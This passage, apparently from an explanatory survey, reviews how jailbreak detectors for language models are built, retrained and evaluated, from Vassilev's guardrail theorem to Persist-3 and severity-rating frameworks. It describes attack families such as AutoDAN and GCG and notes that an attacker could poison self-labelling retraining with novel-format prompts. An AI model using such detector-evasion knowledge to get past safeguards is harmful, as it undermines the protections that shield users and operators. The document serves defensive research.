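- Every guardrail is a computation. The paper models it as a checker C(T, p), which returns 1 only if the statement T is true and p is a proof of it that the checker can verify.

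The theorem then says that for every checker there is a true statement T such that C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

To prove it, Vassilev picks a number n and considers the statement T(x), "every program that outputs the prompt x is longer than n bits". Only finitely many programs have n bits or fewer, and each outputs at most one prompt. Since Γ is infinite, T(x) is true for infinitely many prompts in it. A program could then search through all prompts in Γ and all possible proofs, and output the first x for which the checker accepts a proof of T(x). This program consists of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to store (30 bits if n is a billion), so for a large enough n the whole program is shorter than n bits. If it ever output a prompt x, T(x) would be false even though the checker had accepted a proof of it. The checker can therefore never accept a proof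 of T(x) for any prompt in Γ, although T(x) is true for infinitely many of them.

T(x) concerns how long a program has to be to print a prompt, but a detector only has to determine whether the prompt asks for something forbidden. The proof also takes x from Γ, which the paper defines as the prompts that the policy blocks, so it never produces a prompt that gets through. A rule that blocks every prompt is a counterexample to the broader claim, because the rule is finite and the theorem applies to it, yet no attack gets past it. Nobody would want such a rule, so a useful theorem would need a condition on how many harmless prompts the guardrails must let through, which this one lacks.

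A second theorem extends the result to real models, which accept prompts of limited length. Vassilev assumes that there are far fewer guardrails than prompts, which is realistic, since a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10⁵⁰⁰⁰ prompts of 1,000 tokens. The limit is practical rather than logical, because the number of possible prompts is finite and a large enough table could in principle list the right verdict for each.

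The second proof also has a gap, because n can no longer grow without limit. A prompt of a million tokens takes about 32 million bits, so for n well above that, T(x) is false for every prompt. The search program has to contain the checker, and a guard model with 8 billion parameters takes about 128 billion bits. This makes the program longer than n, so there is no longer a contradiction.

Vassilev's informal argument is more convincing. Language is ambiguous, so people can hide a request in more ways than any list of rules can cover. His example is a request to show how people break bank encryption, which could be about history, academic cryptography or an actual attack. His conclusion is a reasonable expectation from experience and fits the test results on unseen families, but it has not been proved.

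Even if every detector has a prompt that defeats it, that prompt may be hard to find, and Vassilev points out that his proof doesn't show attackers how to find it. In NIST's announcement of the paper, he describes the goal as making new exploits take more resources to find than attackers have. He recommends that developers constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds.

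The cost of finding a working attack varies widely between models. *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), a press release from a research nonprofit, describes an automated search for universal jailbreaks that combined more than 60 published techniques. FAR.AI defines a universal jailbreak as an attack that succeeds on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in one risk area. Finding one cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The search had found none for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol after spending more than $14,200. The tests covered each model with all its safeguards, so they don't show how well the detectors work on their own. They also used only known techniques, so a model that withstood them could still fail against a new one.

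### Retraining on the detector's own labels

An operator could have people label each week's prompts and retrain the detector on them, but labelling all traffic by hand costs too much. Piet and colleagues tried a cheaper method on JailbreaksOverTime, the dated prompts from 2023 on which their fixed detector slowly got worse. People label only the first month, and the detector labels everything after that:

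1. The developers train the detector, a fine-tuned Llama 3.2 3B, on the first month's human labels.
2. They run it for a week and record its verdict on every prompt.
3. They add these prompts to the training data and treat the verdicts as correct.
4. They retrain the detector on everything collected so far and use the new version for the next week.

At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the fixed detector missed about 4% of attacks over the remaining months, and the self-trained one missed 0.3%. A detector retrained weekly on human labels also missed 0.3%, so the human labels brought no extra benefit in this test.

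A detector can improve by training on its own verdicts because the prompts it flags contain features that earlier versions did not use. Suppose that in January the publisher of the crime novel has a detector that flags letters to the retired detective. In March, readers start writing letters to the author's ghost instead. The detector flags them because of the letter format, and retraining then links the ghost to attacks as well. In May, readers drop the letters and hold a séance with the ghost. The January version would miss the séance, but the retrained version flags it because of the ghost.

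If the séance prompt had arrived in March, before any letters to the ghost, the detector would have labelled it benign, and retraining on that label would have trained it to treat séance prompts as harmless. Self-labelling therefore works only while each new attack is similar enough to earlier ones for the current version to catch it.

### When self-labelling fails

Piet and colleagues varied the set-up to see when the method stops working. The table shows the TPR at a false-positive rate of 1%:

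| Set-up | Never retrained | Retrained on own labels | Retrained on human labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One month of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 99.8% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, weekly retraining | 98.0% | 97.5% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, monthly retraining | 98.0% | 96.7% | 99.8% |
| One week of initial labels, retraining every two months | 98.0% | 96.3% | 99.7% |
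| TinyLlama, one month of initial labels | 93.5% | 94.6% | 99.7% |
| Llama 3.2 3B with only a final classification layer trained | 96.4% | 95.6% | 99.9% |

With human labels, every version stayed at 99.7% or above, including the smallest model, so the failures come from wrong labels rather than from models being too small to learn the new attacks. A detector that starts with too few examples makes more mistakes and is then retrained on them. Waiting longer between updates makes this worse, because the attacks have changed more by the time the detector labels them. With a full month of initial labels, however, monthly retraining did as well as weekly retraining on the last month's prompts.

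Piet and colleagues also tried to save computation by retraining only on the half of the prompts the detector was least certain about, but the TPR fell from 99.8% to 97.8%. Those prompts are the most informative if they are labelled correctly, but the detector is also most likely to mislabel them.

They repeated only the main comparison with different random seeds, and the fixed detector's rate in that comparison had a margin of error of two percentage points. Small differences from the first column, such as 97.5% against 98.0%, may therefore be due to chance. The gap between the detector's own labels and human labels is better evidence.

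A sudden change in attacks is the most serious problem. The weekly retrained detector caught only about one in ten AutoDAN and GCG prompts, neither of which resembles the handwritten templates of 2023. If such prompts arrived in real traffic, the next retraining would add about nine in ten of them to the benign examples. An attacker who knew about the retraining could exploit it by sending many prompts in a new format the detector doesn't yet flag. Piet and colleagues didn't test this.

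### Testing what a template does

To find attacks that retraining misses, Piet and colleagues built a second system, which they call active monitoring. It ignores what a prompt looks like and tests whether its template works. A reusable jailbreak template should get a model to answer many different harmful requests, even if nobody has seen its wording before. The system has three steps:

1. A moderation tool from OpenAI checks the protected model's answer. Only prompts that drew a harmful answer go on to the next step.
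2. GPT-4o-mini separates the payload from the template and puts a placeholder where the payload was. It did this correctly 95% of the time.
3. The system inserts ten known harmful requests into the template, one at a time, and sends the results to Mistral 7B. The moderation tool then checks each answer and records the kind of harm, such as violence or self-harm.

If e is the suspected template and q₁ to q₁₀ are the known requests, the score is

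s(e) = number of different harm categories among the answers to e ∥ q₁, …, e ∥ q₁₀

and the system flags the prompt if s is at least 5. Each of the ten requests belongs to a different category, so a template that works on all of them scores 10.

Counting categories instead of harmful answers avoids the common error of treating a prompt tied to one question as a reusable template. Suppose the publisher keeps ten forbidden questions, about the murderer, the weapon, the motive and so on. If the letters to the retired detective get answers to seven of them, the template scores 7. Another prompt may be so closely tied to the murderer that the chatbot names him whichever question the system inserts. That prompt gets ten forbidden answers but scores only 1.

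On the 2023 prompts, active monitoring had a false-positive rate of 1% and missed 4.1% of the jailbreaks that had drawn a harmful answer. It missed 18.5% of all attempts, because the first step drops any prompt that got a harmless answer. The retrained detector missed only 0.2% at the same false-positive rate. On the two unseen attack families, the order was reversed. The table gives the share of successful attacks caught, with the share of all attempts in brackets:

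| Attack | Retrained detector | Active monitoring |
| --- | --- | --- |
| AutoDAN | 10% (9%) | 51% (40%) |
| GCG | 14% (12%) | 79% (59%) |

Most of the remaining misses occurred because GPT-4o-mini couldn't isolate the template when part of the prompt was nonsense. The embedded templates that Kim and colleagues describe would probably cause the same problem, since they have no single slot for the request. A template that works only on the protected model could also go undetected, because the method tests templates on Mistral 7B.

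Active monitoring needs no training, so it counts as zero-shot in the sense used here. It is not strictly zero-shot, because Piet and colleagues chose the ten requests by trying them with well-known jailbreaks on Mistral and Vicuna, and the examples that show GPT-4o-mini how to split a prompt come from real jailbreaks.

False alarms occur mainly because Mistral sometimes answers a harmful request that contains no jailbreak, or because the moderation tool flags harmless text containing words such as "wound". When attacks are rare, even a 1% false-positive rate would leave analysts reviewing mostly harmless prompts. The system also needs an answer from the protected model and up to ten more from Mistral, so it is better suited to finding new attacks than to blocking them as they arrive.

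Adding active monitoring's verdicts to those of the retrained detector changed little on the 2023 data. The true-positive rate rose from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1% to 1.1%. Active monitoring should help more when a new family of jailbreaks appears, because analysts could add the prompts it finds, correctly labelled, to the detector's training data.

### Noticing an unfamiliar source of attacks

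Retraining and active monitoring both evaluate one prompt at a time. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (Qian, Cui et al., 2026) instead tests whether any known attack method could have produced a sequence of attack prompts. A source, in the paper's terms, is an attack method applied to a particular protected model. The paper's detector, Persist-3, raises an alarm when no known source explains the recent prompts.

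For each new prompt, Persist-3 takes the protected model's hidden state, reduces it to at most 32 numbers and measures its Mahalanobis distance from each known source. It then compares that distance with those of calibration prompts from the same source:

pₖ(x) = (1 + number of calibration prompts from source k at least as far away as x) / (nₖ + 1)

where nₖ is the number of calibration prompts for source k. If 4 of 99 calibration prompts are at least as far away, p is 5/100, or 0.05. A small p-value is evidence against that source. Persist-3 measures the evidence as −log p, which is 3.0 in this case and averages about 1 for prompts that really do come from the source.

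One odd prompt proves little, so Persist-3 averages the evidence against each source over the last ten prompts. It then takes the lowest average:

Cₜ = minₖ (1/10) Σᵣ −log pₖ(xᵣ), over the last ten prompts

A high C means even the best-fitting source fits the prompts poorly. Persist-3 raises an alarm when C reaches a threshold three times in a row.

In an invented example, the publisher knows two sources, letters and ciphers. Prompts from either one have evidence of 1 against their own source and 4 against the other. Readers have been sending letters and then switch to an unseen attack, which has evidence of 3 against letters and 3.5 against ciphers. The table compares this with a switch from letters to ciphers:

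| Prompts since the switch | C, switch to the unseen attack | C, switch to ciphers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.6 | 1.9 |
| 4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 6 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| 7 | 2.4 | 1.9 |
| 8 | 2.6 | 1.6 |
| 9 | 2.8 | 1.3 |

With a threshold of 2, Persist-3 detects the unseen attack at its seventh prompt, but it also raises a false alarm at the sixth cipher prompt because a mixture of letters and ciphers doesn't fit either source alone. Raising the threshold to 2.3 avoids the false alarm but delays detection of the attack to the ninth prompt. Qian and colleagues therefore use sequences from known sources, including sequences that switch between them, to set the threshold so that at most 1% of the steady sequences and 5% of the switching ones raise an alarm.

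Their main rival method, SR-DKW, combines the evidence across sources at each prompt and then accumulates it over the whole sequence. It uses the Shiryaev–Roberts procedure, a standard way to detect a change in a stream of data. Weak evidence can add up over hundreds of prompts, but old prompts can keep affecting the result. Persist-3's decision depends only on the last 12 prompts, the span of three consecutive ten-prompt windows.

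Qian and colleagues tested both methods with eleven attack sources and four protected models: Llama-2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They held out one source at a time. Each test sequence had 1,000 prompts and switched to the held-out source at prompt 501:

| Method | Unseen sources detected | False alarms after a switch between known sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Persist-3 | 45.8% | 0.6% |
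| SR-DKW, whole history | 64.8% | 0.3% |
| SR-DKW, last ten prompts | 37.7% | 0.3% |

Neither Persist-3 nor the full version of SR-DKW raised an alarm on any of 1,835 sequences from a single known source. The detection rates are uncertain because only eleven sources were available to hold out. The 95% intervals are 33.5% to 62.7% for Persist-3 and 49.0% to 79.3% for SR-DKW.

Persist-3 missed more than half of the switches, even with 500 prompts from the unseen source in each sequence. More prompts don't help much if the detector can't easily distinguish a new attack from a known one. Across the eleven sources, the detection rate had a correlation of 0.98 with the average evidence against the nearest known source. This is roughly what we would expect, since Persist-3 compares that average with its threshold.

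Qian and colleagues also derived a lower limit on the probability of an alarm:

P(alarm) ≥ 1 − L Σₖ exp(−2WΔₖ²/bₖ²)

Here W is the window length, L is the number of consecutive crossings, Δₖ is how far the average evidence against source k exceeds the threshold, and bₖ is log(nₖ + 1). The sum runs over all known sources. The limit applies once every prompt used in the decision comes from the new source. With ten known sources, 99 calibration prompts for each and Δₖ = 1, a ten-prompt window gives a negative number, which guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a 95% chance of an alarm would take a window of 68 prompts. The formula shows why attacks close to a known source are hard to detect, but it guarantees little for a window as short as the one in the experiments.

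### What happens after the alarm

Once Persist-3 raises an alarm, the operator can send every later prompt in the sequence to a stricter review. To estimate the benefit, Qian and colleagues replayed recorded attacks on Llama-2 7B, of which 1,729 had originally succeeded. They added each monitor to MTK, which compares prompts with benign and harmful references, and to PromptGuard 2. The table shows the share of successful attacks that the system would have intercepted:

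| Guardrail | Alone | With Persist-3 | With SR-DKW |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| MTK | 39.7% | 47.1% | 49.7% |
| PromptGuard 2 | 30.4% | 37.4% | 40.0% |

These gains of 7 to 10 points hold only if the stricter review stops every harmful answer. Of every 100 additional prompts sent to review, only 5 to 8 were attacks that had worked, and the rest were attacks that had failed anyway.

All these sequences contain only attack prompts, so the results don't show how Persist-3 handles benign traffic. It flags whatever doesn't match a known attack, and most harmless prompts don't match one either, so a run of gardening questions could trigger it. In a service where 1 prompt in 1,000 is an attack, a window of ten consecutive prompts would contain an attack only about 1% of the time.

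An operator would therefore have to separate likely attacks from other prompts first. One option is to monitor only the prompts that an existing detector flags, but attacks that the detector misses would never reach Persist-3. Another is to monitor each suspicious account separately. This would also prevent false alarms caused by mixing prompts from several attackers who use different known methods, but few accounts may send enough prompts to fill the window.

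### Learning from a few examples

Once someone has found a new attack, the detector can learn from it directly. In 2024, Peng and colleagues proposed doing this with only a handful of examples, an approach described in *Rapid Response* (2024). A language model first summarises the strategy behind an observed jailbreak and then writes many new prompts that use it. The paper calls this step jailbreak proliferation. It compared five ways of using the new prompts:

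- writing text patterns that match the attack
- fine-tuning a guard model
- giving the guard model examples in its instructions
- adding a defensive instruction to the user's prompt
- classifying prompts by their embeddings.

The guard model was Llama Guard 2 8B, and the benign examples came from WildChat. Several of the methods made the attacks much less effective, and the methods generally worked better with more examples of each attack. After fine-tuning the guard model, Peng and colleagues reset its threshold so that the system refused as many prompts as before. Otherwise, the guard model could have caught more attacks simply by flagging more prompts overall.

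Rapid response tries to shorten how long a new attack works, rather than recognise it the first time it appears. But it can teach the guard model to flag every prompt that uses the new template, even harmless ones. A steady refusal rate on ordinary WildChat prompts wouldn't reveal this. To prevent it, the same language model could write harmless requests in the new template as benign examples.

An update can also worsen detection of other attacks. This happened on Mistral 7B when Tehabsim and colleagues added prompts in one suffix attack's format to MTK's reference set. A developer should therefore retest the detector on older attacks and benign prompts after each update.

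Persist-3 suggests a later version of the same cycle. After an alarm, the operator could collect prompts from the unfamiliar source and add that source to the list of known ones, if someone can check which prompts were successful attacks. Outside researchers can also supply examples. Anthropic lets them submit possible cybersecurity jailbreaks of Claude Fable 5 through HackerOne, a platform for reporting security flaws.

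Reporting a jailbreak doesn't always lead to a quick fix. Gleave leads FAR.AI, which tests models for several developers. In *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*, he writes that the developers listen to FAR.AI's reports but dispute how serious the jailbreaks are, set their own timetables for updates and don't promise to act.

### Which attacks to answer first

A shared measure of severity could settle some of these disputes and help developers decide which attacks to add to a detector first. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, has drafted such a measure for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks. According to Kumari, in *Explained*, it is meant to give developers a common way to decide which weaknesses need attention.

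Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* describes the four scores, each from 0 to 3:

| Score | What 0 means | What 3 means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Capability gain | No better than existing models and tools | Close to what the model could do without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one action or target | Works across at least two unrelated kinds of cyberattack |
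| Ease of deployment | An expert has to guide the model throughout | A novice can run it with little effort |
| Ease of discovery | Requires a large budget, special access or special equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the last two measure likelihood. Together they give a rating from low to critical, but capability gain limits how much the other scores can change that rating. A jailbreak that gets a model to flood a website with traffic may score 0 on capability gain, because attackers can already buy that service. Ordinary policies and security ratings should still cover a jailbreak that scores 0.

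Ratings on the scale change as technology improves. Anthropic's similar draft from July 2026 gives the example of Log4Shell, a serious flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that helped a model find Log4Shell before then would have been severe. The same jailbreak would get the lowest rating today because every security scanner detects the flaw. Anthropic's draft also lets developers raise a rating when they have no quick fix, which could apply to an attack family that a detector can't learn to recognise.

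Other ratings would put attacks in a different order. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses the formula

score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

where BV and BM are the shares of vendors and models that the attack affects, RT is the share of subjects it works on, and FD is the quality of the answers. An attack that affects 3 of 5 vendors and 7 of 10 models, works on 2 of 3 subjects and gets answers of 80% quality scores 6.95. This formula doesn't consider whether the attacker could have got the same help elsewhere. A jailbreak that worked everywhere but produced only freely available information could score 10 here and 0 for capability gain on the Forum's scale.

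The Forum's scores are more useful to a detector's developer when combined with the detector's miss rate. A highly rated jailbreak may need no update if the detector already catches it, while a moderately rated one that it always misses may justify an immediate update. The Forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until December 21 and advises against relying on it before then. The draft also covers only cyberattacks, so developers can't use it to decide how urgently to respond to a jailbreak that gets help with a chemical weapon.
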